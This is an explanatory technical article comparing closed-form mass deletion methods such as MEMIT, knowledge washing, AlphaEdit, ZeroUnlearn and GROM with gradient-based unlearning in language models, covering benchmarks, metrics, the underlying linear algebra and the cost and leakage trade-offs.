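# Closed-form mass deletion and gradient-based unlearning compared on cost, retained utility and leakage

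## What deleting thousands of facts involves and how success is measured

Machine unlearning is the removal of selected information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. A person may demand erasure of personal data under European privacy law, a publisher may object to a model that reproduces its articles, and a developer may want to remove information about weapons. Retraining without the unwanted data would remove its influence, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 180 papers on cheaper substitutes. They describe the common goal as making the model stop memorizing the targeted content while keeping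 everything else.

Two families of methods can try to delete thousands of facts at once. Closed-form methods solve a system of linear equations for a change to a few of the model's weight matrices. Gradient-based methods train the model further to stop it from producing the facts.

### Facts, forget sets and retain sets

Deleting facts in bulk requires a uniform format, and much of the work uses triples of a subject, a relation and an object. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak), which becomes the sentence "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". Removing the last word turns the sentence into a test. A model that continues with "Toorak" has stored the fact, and after a successful deletion it should continue with something arbitrary or with nothing.

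A triple states a fact in only one direction. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, point out that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate treatment, so one fact about the world can take up two entries on a deletion list. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives "Paris is situated in" as a paraphrase of "Paris is located in", and Marseille as a neighboring subject for which the answer is also France. After the fact about Paris is deleted, the model should no longer answer "France" to either wording, but it should still place Marseille in France. If the paraphrase still produces the deleted answer, this is called paraphrase leakage.

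The forget set is the facts or texts that the model should stop reproducing. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal definition in which the retain set is all the remaining training data, and the ideal outcome is a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Few people who delete facts from a language model have its full training data, so in practice they use a much smaller sample as the retain set during deletion to preserve the model's other behavior.

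### Where a model keeps its facts

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP's first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its width (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A simple nonlinear function then transforms each entry, and a second matrix, the output matrix, projects the result back to the original width.

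*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) observed that this computation is almost identical to a key-value memory, a store that returns a value when given a matching key. It conjectured that each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text and that its partner in the second matrix makes the tokens that usually follow more likely. Closed-form deletion builds on a coarser version from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treat the whole vector entering the output matrix as the key and the whole vector leaving it as the value. For example, at the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value adds what the model has stored about it, including that it is in Seattle.

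Their evidence came from a causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 factual statements through the model normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the same noise but one internal state restored from the normal run. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the MLP and attention contributions separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

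That is decent evidence that middle MLP layers take part in recalling facts, but weaker evidence that a fact is stored in one specific place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reported surprising differences between what causal tracing locates and how editing behaves. In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that editing methods assume the targeted knowledge can be isolated cleanly, and that this is only approximately true at scale.

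### The two families

Closed-form deletion treats a model's facts as literal key-value pairs. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes a key and a replacement value for every targeted fact. It then solves a least-squares problem for a weight change that fits the new pairs while changing the values for ordinary keys as little as possible. It spreads this change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). Meng and colleagues built MEMIT to insert facts, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it as the representative editor of its type. To delete a fact, the experimenter requests an empty answer by replacing "Toorak", for example, with the end-of-text marker. Knowledge washing, which Wang and colleagues call LAW, starts from the MEMIT update and then optimizes it to further disturb the outputs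 for the targeted facts, so only its starting point is closed-form. Both methods take facts as triples, but *GROM* (2026) applied a closed-form edit to news articles and books.

Gradient-based unlearning does not need a theory of where the model stores facts. It defines a loss, a number that gets lower as less of the forget set appears in the model's answers, then reduces it by adjusting the weights in many small steps. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the old answers less likely, with a push that weakens as their probability falls. Refusal fine-tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, describe the usual setup as a forgetting objective plus a second term that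 protects performance on a retain set. The experimenter chooses how much weight to give that second term, and the choice considerably affects the results.

### The test sets

Three collections contain real facts that models learned in their original training. One of them, zsRE, goes back to *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned relations into ordinary questions, so that "residence" might become "Where does James Gobbo live?" According to *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2018), the underlying data come from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The version that Wang and colleagues used for deletion has 19,086 facts.

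The CounterFact dataset comes from the 2022 paper on locating facts in GPT. Each of the dataset's 21,919 records pairs a true statement with a false alternative, such as the claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, and adds two paraphrased prompts and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. Removing conflicting records leaves 20,877. Editing experiments use the false alternatives, but deleting a fact requires only the true statement.

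Wiki-Latest is far larger, with 332,036 valid facts. To build it, Wang and colleagues extracted about 16 million triples from a Wikipedia dump, had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite a million of them as sentences, and kept only valid facts.

TOFU and PISTOL use invented information, which the experimenter first has to teach the model. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists two further sets of real-world questions, with 100 on real authors and 117 on general facts. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) repurposed those 217 questions to study unlearning of knowledge from the model's original training.

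*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced PISTOL, which consists of synthetic contracts between parties with names like Empblq LLC. Its first dataset has 20 contracts with 20 questions each. The same company signs several contracts, so deleting one contract puts related facts at risk. This risk is smaller in TOFU, whose fictional authors are almost unrelated to one another.

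MUSE tests the unlearning of documents rather than single facts. The forget set in its news part is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles. Its other part targets the Harry Potter books, which total 1.1 million tokens in one of the paper's tables and 3.3 million in another. The retain set for that part holds fan-written encyclopedia articles about the same books. Lee and colleagues score six properties: no verbatim recall, no recall of content, no sign that the text was ever in the training data, preserved utility, stability under larger requests, and stability under repeated requests. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues describe it as measuring how much knowledge about subjects such as biological agents, chemical synthesis and cyberattacks remains after unlearning.

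### The measures

The targeted facts are all ones the model could give before deletion, and residual accuracy is the share it still gives afterwards. Wang and colleagues let the model generate ten tokens and count a fact as present if the right answer appears among them.

ROUGE is a family of scores for word overlap between the model's answer and a reference. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order. When the reference is long, a wrong answer can still score high. For example, one TOFU reference is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that ends the same sentence with "Romance" scores 0.8 despite getting the fact wrong. PISTOL keeps its answers short for this reason.

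Answer probability avoids the problem of wording by looking at how likely the model finds the reference answer, with an adjustment for length. It can also expose what Maini and colleagues call an illusion of forgetting, where the model's top answer changes but the old one remains just as probable. Their truth ratio goes a step further and compares false answers with a paraphrase of the true one:

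$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased true answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

A ratio well below 1 on the forget set means the model still favors the correct answer. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares these ratios with those of a model that never saw the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. All of these scores depend on how the model responds to particular questions, so a good score cannot show that the information has left the weights.

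The remaining measures concern damage. Specificity is accuracy on facts that should not have changed, and it depends heavily on which facts are tested. zsRE picks them at random, which Meng and colleagues found insensitive because damage is most likely among neighbors of the edited subject. CounterFact tests those neighbors. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. A value of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. GPT2-XL starts at 10.63 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Wang and colleagues treat models with extreme perplexity as destroyed.

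They also average accuracy over LAMBADA and two multiple-choice tests with mostly four options per question. Blind guessing scores about 0.25 on the multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on LAMBADA, so an average near 0.17 is no better than guessing.

Maini and colleagues compute TOFU's model utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores: ROUGE, answer probability and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, the real authors and the world facts. A single very low score reduces the harmonic mean far more than the ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

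Forgetting and utility have to be read together because wrecking a model is an easy way to make it forget. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Model after deletion | Residual accuracy | Accuracy on other known facts | Perplexity | Distance from ideal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 11 | 100 |
| Timid deletion | 60% | 99% | 11 | 60 |
| Careful deletion | 8% | 95% | 12 | 9 |
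| Collapsed, repeats one word | 0% | 0% | over 10 billion | 100 |

The collapsed model scores best on residual accuracy alone. The last column uses the formula for PISTOL's deviation score, with accuracy in place of ROUGE, to measure the straight-line distance from a model that has lost every targeted fact and kept all the others. On this measure, the collapsed model does no better than the unchanged one. A collapsed model has also scored well in a real experiment. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 new facts, it got excellent scores on the probability-based test of those facts but could no longer generate usable text.

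### Stated size and effective size

Nobody can delete a fact that the model never knew. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each model over the whole of Wiki-Latest first and deleted only the facts it answered correctly. That shrinks the job considerably, and the two smaller collections show the same gap:

| Collection | Stated facts | Known to GPT2-XL | Known to GPT-J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wiki-Latest | 332,036 | 26,896 (8.1%) | 40,182 (12.1%) |
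| CounterFact | 20,877 | 3,680 (17.6%) | 5,702 (27.3%) |
| zsRE | 19,086 | 1,212 (6.4%) | 1,951 (10.2%) |

The largest of these experiments thus deletes about 40,000 facts, and a headline figure of 332,036 overstates this eightfold. The filter is still the right choice, because without it GPT2-XL would appear to have forgotten 92% of Wiki-Latest before any deletion. But it also gives the two models different tasks, since GPT-J has to lose about 50% more facts than GPT2-XL from the same collection. A fact also counts as known only if the answer appeared within ten tokens of one particular prompt, so the deletion leaves out facts that the model would have produced only under another wording.

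With invented data the gap has a different cause, which is the small size of the forget sets. Fine-tuning on TOFU raises the ROUGE score of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.36 to 0.98, so the model knows nearly all of the data, but the largest standard forget set contains only 400 of the 4,000 pairs. PISTOL deletes a single contract, which accounts for 20 of the 400 pairs in its first dataset.

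## How closed-form deletion computes its weight change, and its limits

MEMIT deletes facts by changing the output matrices of several MLP layers. If $W$ is one of these matrices, the edited model uses $W + \Delta$ in its place, where

$$\Delta = R\,K_e^{\top}\left(KK^{\top} + K_eK_e^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Each column of $K_e$ is the key of one targeted fact. The matching column of $R$ is the new value for that key minus the value the layer returns now. The matrix $KK^{\top}$ summarizes the keys that pass through the layer in ordinary text. $\Delta$ is the solution of one linear system built from these matrices, and solving it is the only closed-form step. Computing the matrices requires running the model many thousands of times, and computing $R$ also requires gradient descent.

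### Keys and new values

To obtain a fact's key, Meng and colleagues put random prefixes in front of its subject and run the model on each version. They record the vector that enters the output matrix at the subject's last token, then average these vectors so that the key depends less on any one context. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) uses 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens.

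These models process text from left to right, so the state at the subject's last token cannot depend on the words after it. In MEMIT, "James Gobbo resides in" and "James Gobbo was born in" therefore share a key. If only his residence is in the forget set, questions about his birthplace also retrieve the changed value. If both facts are in the set, the solution is a compromise between two new values for the same key. Wang and colleagues' LAW takes the key at the last token of the whole prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", so different relations give different keys.

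The new value must make the end-of-text marker the likely answer. Meng and colleagues freeze all the weights and add a vector to the model's state at the subject's last token, in the last layer they plan to edit. They adjust this vector by gradient descent until the model predicts the desired answer after various prefixes. On GPT-J they take 25 steps per fact and cap the vector's length at three quarters of the original state's length.

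At that rate, processing the 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts stored in GPT-J would take about a million steps, and this stage accounts for most of MEMIT's running time. It still differs from gradient-based unlearning because each step adjusts a single vector for a single fact, and the weights don't change until the linear solve.

### The linear solve

Take a single layer first. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory that holds keys $K$ with values $V$, and they suppose that pretraining chose $W$ to fit these pairs with the smallest total squared error. A matrix with that property satisfies

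$$W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

They then add the targeted facts, with keys $K_e$ and new values $V_e$, and look for the change that best fits old and new pairs together:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_e - V_e\|^2$$

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of all squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W+\Delta)\left(KK^{\top} + K_eK_e^{\top}\right) = VK^{\top} + V_eK_e^{\top}$$

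Subtracting the first equation removes the unknown $V$ and leaves

$$\Delta\left(KK^{\top} + K_eK_e^{\top}\right) = (V_e - WK_e)K_e^{\top}$$

The bracket on the right is $R$, and multiplying both sides by the inverse gives MEMIT's formula.

The result does not depend on the starting assumption of least-squares training, which language models don't use. Gupta and colleagues derive the same formula by defining the values to preserve as the layer's current outputs, $WK$.

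MEMIT's formula, as Meng and colleagues write it, includes a term, $KK^{\top}$, that protects existing knowledge. The term is only a penalty, so the solution can still alter that knowledge to fit the edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes MEMIT as having no protective term, but it writes the formula with a multiple of the identity matrix in place of $KK^{\top}$.

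The keys that pretraining stored are also unknown, but the formula uses only their sum of products, $KK^{\top}$. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, averaging $kk^{\top}$ over the keys and multiplying by a number $\lambda$. In effect, $\lambda$ is the number of ordinary keys weighed against the targeted facts. They set it to 15,000 on GPT-J. Higher settings preserved more of the model's behavior but made the edits less successful, and the combined score peaked near 10,000.

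In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger deletions gave preservation less weight relative to forgetting, even when $\lambda$ was raised. For GPT2-XL, they used a $\lambda$ of 20,000 on zsRE and CounterFact and 100,000 on Wiki-Latest, but the number of targeted facts rose faster. Dividing $\lambda$ by that number gives about 17 ordinary keys per fact on zsRE, 5.4 on CounterFact and 3.7 on Wiki-Latest. For GPT-J the figures are 26, 18 and 2.5.

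### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys have only two entries and that the forget set contains one fact with key $(3,0)$. If $KK^{\top}$ is the identity matrix $I$, the matrix to invert is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the change is $\Delta = R\,(0.3,\ 0)$. For the targeted key, the output moves by $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ times $R$, or 90% of the way to the new value. An unrelated input $(1,1)$ also has a component along the first axis, so its output shifts by 30% of $R$.

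With $KK^{\top} = 9I$, ordinary keys count nine times as much. The change shrinks to $R\,(1/6,\ 0)$, the targeted output moves only 50% of the way, and the unrelated output shifts by about 17%. The unrelated shift is a third of the targeted one in both cases, so a stronger penalty only weakens the whole edit.

The ratio improves when $KK^{\top}$ has a useful shape. Suppose ordinary keys lie mostly along the direction $(1,1)$:

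| Ordinary keys | $KK^{\top}$ | Targeted output moves | Output for (1,1) shifts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spread evenly, low weight | $I$ | 90% | 30% |
| Spread evenly, high weight | $9I$ | 50% | 17% |
| Mostly along (1,1) | $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ | 83% | 6% |

In the last row, the solve shifts the weight change away from the crowded direction, to $R\,(0.28,\ -0.22)$. The two entries nearly cancel for the input $(1,1)$ but not for $(3,0)$. The estimate of $KK^{\top}$ therefore has to come from text that resembles what the model should still handle. Wang and colleagues could not get MEMIT to work well on Llama-2-7B, and they list a poorly matched text sample as one possible reason.

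### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 13 to 17 in GPT2-XL, starting with the lowest. In GPT-J, the first of these layers is assigned a sixth of the needed change, the next a fifth of what is left, then a quarter, and so on until the last layer is assigned the rest. Meng and colleagues rerun the model after each edit to collect new keys, because changing layer 3 alters the input to layer 4.

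Spreading the weight change across several layers helps make up for layers that achieve less than their share. An early layer's shortfall is passed to the later layers, though no layer follows the last one to correct its shortfall. If every layer achieved 90% of its share and the layers did not otherwise interact, they would achieve about 98% of the total change, compared with 90% for a single layer. If every layer achieved half its share, the total would be 77%.

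### Knowledge washing

LAW drops the replacement value. Wang and colleagues argue that MEMIT stores a new value, the end-of-text answer, in a finite memory, whereas deletion should remove something. They rule out refitting the layer to every stored pair except the targeted ones, because the stored values are unknown. Using the layer's current outputs in place of those values would not help, because the current weights already fit them perfectly. The best weight change would be zero, which would leave the targeted facts in place.

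They therefore reward disturbance directly. With $K_w$ for the keys of the facts to wash away, LAW's problem is

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

The weight change should move the outputs for targeted facts as far as possible while keeping the disturbance to ordinary outputs within the limit $\beta$. Neither the objective nor the limit specifies where the outputs for targeted facts should go. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the right answer was Norway, but the washed model said Denmark.

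A least-squares error is shaped like a bowl, and a linear solve finds its lowest point. LAW requires the highest point of a bowl within a boundary, which is a non-convex problem. Setting the derivative to zero would give a change that does not disturb the targeted facts at all, so Wang and colleagues use an iterative optimizer instead of a closed-form solve.

The result depends heavily on where the optimizer starts. In GPT2-XL with $\beta = 0.2$, 88% of the zsRE facts and 92% of the CounterFact facts remained when it started from small random numbers. When it started from MEMIT's update under the same limit, 0.1% and 13% remained. MEMIT's update accounts for most of that deletion, since on its own it leaves 5% and 19%.

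The problem, as Wang and colleagues write it, is a form of the eigenvector problem, in which every local maximum is also a global one. This contradicts their suspicion that the random start leads to a poor local optimum.

The optimal solution may delete facts poorly because the objective measures total disturbance, not the number of facts disturbed. The optimum therefore puts all of the permitted change into the one direction that increases the total most. For example, with two targeted keys, $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and $KK^{\top} = I$, the optimum changes the layer only along the first axis and leaves the second fact untouched. MEMIT's update already covers every fact, and moving only a short way from it would avoid this problem. That would explain the result, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

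In their main experiments they measure the disturbance $\beta_0$ that MEMIT's update causes in each layer and allow LAW 10% more. They also tried other limits on GPT2-XL. The unedited model averages 0.511 on their three reasoning tests:

| Limit $\beta$ | zsRE residual accuracy | Reasoning after zsRE | CounterFact residual accuracy | Reasoning after CounterFact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.05\,\beta_0$ | 0.7% | 0.511 | 12.7% | 0.491 |
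| $1.1\,\beta_0$ | 0.5% | 0.511 | 10.9% | 0.488 |
| $1.2\,\beta_0$ | 0.1% | 0.509 | 9.7% | 0.477 |
| $1.5\,\beta_0$ | 0.0% | 0.501 | 6.6% | 0.460 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.510 | 43.2% | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.478 | 12.6% | 0.483 |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.375 | 2.4% | 0.385 |

A looser limit removes more facts but lowers reasoning scores more. Setting the limit relative to MEMIT's disturbance works better than using one fixed number for all layers. On zsRE, a relative limit of $1.2\,\beta_0$ and a fixed limit of 0.2 both leave 0.1% of the facts, but the fixed limit lowers reasoning scores by about 3 points, while the relative limit leaves them almost unchanged. CounterFact is harder at every setting. Reducing residual accuracy from 10.9% to 2.4% lowers the reasoning average from 0.488 to 0.385 and raises perplexity on LAMBADA to 36.

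In LAW, Wang and colleagues also retest the model before editing each layer and target only the facts it still gives. Without this step, residual accuracy on Wiki-Latest was 24% instead of 19%, but perplexity was slightly better, at 12.4 instead of 13.3.

### AlphaEdit and the search for unused directions

MEMIT's penalty allows some damage to ordinary outputs if the edit gains enough from it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the penalty with a prohibition. They allow the change to act only in directions where ordinary keys have no component, which together form the null space. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto these directions, then $PK = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves ordinary outputs exactly as they were:

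$$(W + \Delta P)K = WK$$

To find $P$, they collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples and split $KK^{\top}$ into its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the ordinary keys extend in that direction. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and build $P$ from the rest. For a single batch of facts, the best change is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_e^{\top}P\left(K_eK_e^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

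For later batches, the method adds a term that protects the earlier edits. The projection depends only on ordinary keys, so it is computed once and reused.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose all ordinary keys lie exactly along $(1,1)$. The null space is then the direction $(1,-1)$. The targeted output moves 82% of the way, about as far as in the last row of the earlier table, and the output for $(1,1)$ does not move. But if the targeted key were $(2,2)$, it would have no component in the null space, and AlphaEdit could not change its output. This is a particular concern for deletion, because the facts to delete are already stored in the model and their keys may closely resemble the ordinary keys.

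The theorem also does not apply exactly in practice. Gupta and colleagues point out that $KK^{\top}$ is invertible, and so has no null space, once it includes as many independent keys as a key has entries. They find that this always holds in practice. AlphaEdit therefore uses directions in which ordinary keys have small but nonzero components, and the cut-off of 0.01 determines how small. Large damage on the sampled keys is unlikely but still possible, and the method gives no guarantee for keys outside the sample.

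Suresh and Hariharan's measurements fit this reading. They inserted 2,000 false CounterFact statements with AlphaEdit. Specificity, measured on facts about neighboring subjects, fell from 89% to 69% on Llama-3-8B and from 83% to 76% on GPT-J. MEMIT did worse in Fang and colleagues' own tests, with 52% on Llama-3-8B and 64% on GPT-J. At least 99% of the edits in the reproduction succeeded, so the allowed directions were enough to store 2,000 statements about real subjects. When Suresh and Hariharan added more edits in steps of 1,000, performance held up to 3,000 sequential edits and degraded after about 5,000. They attribute this to a null space that is finite and comes from one fixed sample. That is plausible, but measuring performance against the number of edits cannot distinguish this cause from other kinds of accumulated damage.

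The share of dimensions left free for edits depends on which part of the model is edited. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) used a similar projection to protect harmless questions about dangerous subjects. It edited the output matrices of attention layers in the last quarter of four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On average, 8% of the dimensions carried 95% of the variation in harmless inputs, which left 92% free. Protecting 99% of the variation, with larger samples, left between 27% and 73% free.

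Even with plenty of free dimensions, Ronchetti's closed-form edit left both models scoring above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP's cyberattack questions. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4% to 31.5% in Granite-4.2-3B. The MLP output matrices that MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit take longer input vectors and may have quite a different number of free dimensions.

### ZeroUnlearn's multiplicative edit

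MEMIT, LAW and AlphaEdit all add a matrix to $W$. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies $W$ by a matrix $D$ to give $DW$, so $D$ acts on the layer's outputs. $D$ is meant to make the outputs for targeted facts orthogonal to their old values and close to a neutral value, such as the one that produces the end-of-text marker, while leaving the outputs for retained keys unchanged.

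To guarantee the right angles, they build a projection $P$ that removes every direction the old values of the targeted facts occupy. Least squares takes care of the other two aims and gives

$$D = P(A + W)W^{\top}\left(W(B + I)W^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where $A = V_eK_e^{\top} + VK^{\top}$ pairs keys with the outputs they should produce and $B = K_eK_e^{\top} + KK^{\top}$ is the matrix that MEMIT inverts.

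This design can damage retained facts because $P$ acts on every output of the layer. Suppose a deleted fact had the value $(1,0)$ and a retained fact has the value $(1,1)$. After the edit, no output can have a component along the first axis, so the retained fact can keep at most $(0,1)$.

Each deleted fact can remove up to one direction. After $n$ deletions, at least $d - n$ directions remain, where $d$ is the length of a value, a quarter of the key's length. It is 1,600 in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. In a model the size of GPT2-XL, deleting 50 facts, the number in Lin and colleagues' few-shot tests, would leave at least 1,550 directions. Deleting the 1,212 zsRE facts that GPT2-XL can recall would leave at least 388, and deleting the 3,680 CounterFact facts it can recall could leave none. If the old values spanned the whole space, $P$ would be zero and the edited MLP layer would output zero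 for every input. Facts with similar old values would remove fewer directions, so the loss could be much smaller.

For larger forget sets, Lin and colleagues return to adding a matrix and protect retained keys with a projection like AlphaEdit's. The best change then solves a Sylvester equation, in which other matrices multiply the unknown one from both sides. Their exact solution stacks the unknown entries into one vector and inverts a matrix with $d^2$ rows, which takes on the order of $d^6$ operations and storage for $d^4$ numbers. At GPT2-XL's size, the matrix to invert would hold 6.6 trillion numbers, or about 26 terabytes at four bytes each.

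Lin and colleagues call this intractable and switch to gradient descent for sets such as the 1,000 facts in their larger test. The objective is convex, so gradient descent approaches the same solution, but it is no longer closed-form deletion.

The number of operations grows with the sixth power of the dimension only because the entries are stacked, though. All the matrices in the equation are symmetric, and those to the right of the unknown share their eigenvectors, so a change of coordinates can give each unknown entry its own simple equation. The number of operations needed to find these coordinates grows with the cube of the dimension, much as it does for MEMIT's inversion. An exact solution for many facts should therefore be feasible to compute, and Lin and colleagues' return to gradient descent is weak evidence that closed-form methods must be replaced as forget sets grow.

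### GROM's ridge solution

GROM goes back to an additive change and, unlike MEMIT, uses no gradients at any stage. If $X_r$ holds $r$ keys from the retain set and $X_f$ holds $s$ keys from the forget set, *GROM* defines the change as the solution of

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \frac{w_r}{r}\|\Delta X_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|\Delta X_f - T\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta\|^2$$

The matrix $T$ says how far, and in which direction, each forget-set output should move. The weights $w_r$ and $w_f$ set the balance between retaining and forgetting, and the last term keeps the change small. This kind of penalized least squares is known as ridge regression. As long as $\mu$ is positive, there is exactly one solution:

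$$\Delta = \frac{w_f}{s}\,T X_f^{\top}\left(\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^{\top} + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^{\top} + \mu I\right)^{-1}$$

This is close to MEMIT's formula, with $T$ in place of $R$. MEMIT finds each column of $R$ by gradient descent, but GROM computes $T$ from the model's final matrix, which turns the last layer's state into a score for every possible next token. Each token's row in that matrix points in the direction that raises the token's score most. GROM pushes the output in the opposite direction for every token of the answer to be forgotten.

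GROM pushes less on tokens that are also common in the retain set. A token that makes up 1% of the forget set and 0.2% of the retain set gets 80% of the full push, and a token equally common in both gets none. Without this weighting, GROM would suppress common words like "the" along with the information it is meant to remove. For the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, where the answer is only a letter, GROM instead pushes all forget-set outputs in one random direction.

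MEMIT uses one key per fact, while GROM takes a key at every answer token, or at every token of a document, so it does not need triples. GROM chooses a band of late layers by measuring which layers contribute most to the forget-set tokens' scores.

In MEMIT, ten times as many facts carry ten times as much weight against the ordinary keys, unless the experimenter raises $\lambda$ to match. Because GROM divides by $r$ and $s$, the balance stays the same as facts are added, and each fact counts for less. GROM also samples the keys down to a fixed number, which keeps the amount of computation steady but leaves part of a very large forget set out of the calculation.

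An explicit formula also lets one calculate exactly what each deleted example contributed to the weight change. *GROM* derives this contribution from the inverse already computed, without solving the full system again. Among 400 TOFU pairs, no single example dominated the change. Someone who had to account for one person's deletion request could use this calculation, which has no exact equivalent in gradient-based unlearning.

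### How many facts fit in one matrix

All these formulas return a $\Delta$ for any number of facts, but it may fit the targets badly. An exact fit means $\Delta K_e = R$. For each output entry, this is a system with one equation per fact and one unknown per key entry. When there are more facts than key entries, the keys are linearly dependent, and in general no $\Delta$ satisfies every equation.

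Gupta and colleagues put the key dimension of GPT2-XL at 6,400, and the model card of EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* lists 16,384. These figures can be set against the number of facts that each model knew before deletion:

| Collection | Facts deleted from GPT2-XL | Share of 6,400 | Facts deleted from GPT-J | Share of 16,384 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| zsRE | 1,212 | 19% | 1,951 | 12% |
| CounterFact | 3,680 | 58% | 5,702 | 35% |
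| Wiki-Latest | 26,896 | 420% | 40,182 | 245% |

Only Wiki-Latest has more targets than the keys have dimensions, so it is the only case where one layer certainly cannot fit every target exactly. This is an inference from the matrix sizes, and neither Meng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues make the comparison.

The same reasoning gives a rough measure of how bad the fit can get. In the two-dimensional example, the fact's own entry in $R$ moved its output 90% of the way. Across many facts, these percentages sum to at most 100% times the key dimension. On Wiki-Latest, the average fact's own entry can therefore account for at most 24% of the needed movement in GPT2-XL and 41% in GPT-J. Any further movement has to come from other facts with similar keys and targets.

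The targets in deletion may well be similar, because every fact gets the same end-of-text answer. In the extreme case where every target output is zero, $\Delta = -W$ fits any number of facts, though it ruins the layer. Deletion also does not need an exact fit, since a fact counts as gone once the right answer stops appearing. MEMIT edits five layers in GPT2-XL and six in GPT-J, which together have more key entries than Wiki-Latest has known facts, but it solves for each layer separately and so cannot divide the facts among them optimally. Exceeding the key dimension therefore forces a compromise but does not rule out deletion.

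In practice, problems begin before the number of facts reaches the key dimension. Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to insert CounterFact statements in a single layer, in batch sizes including 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 10,000. The edits worked up to 1,024 facts in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Above those sizes, spreading the edits over several layers gave better results. Both models had difficulty by the next batch size, which is still below the key dimension. In Llama-2-7B, the edits worked only up to 256 facts, and spreading them did not help.

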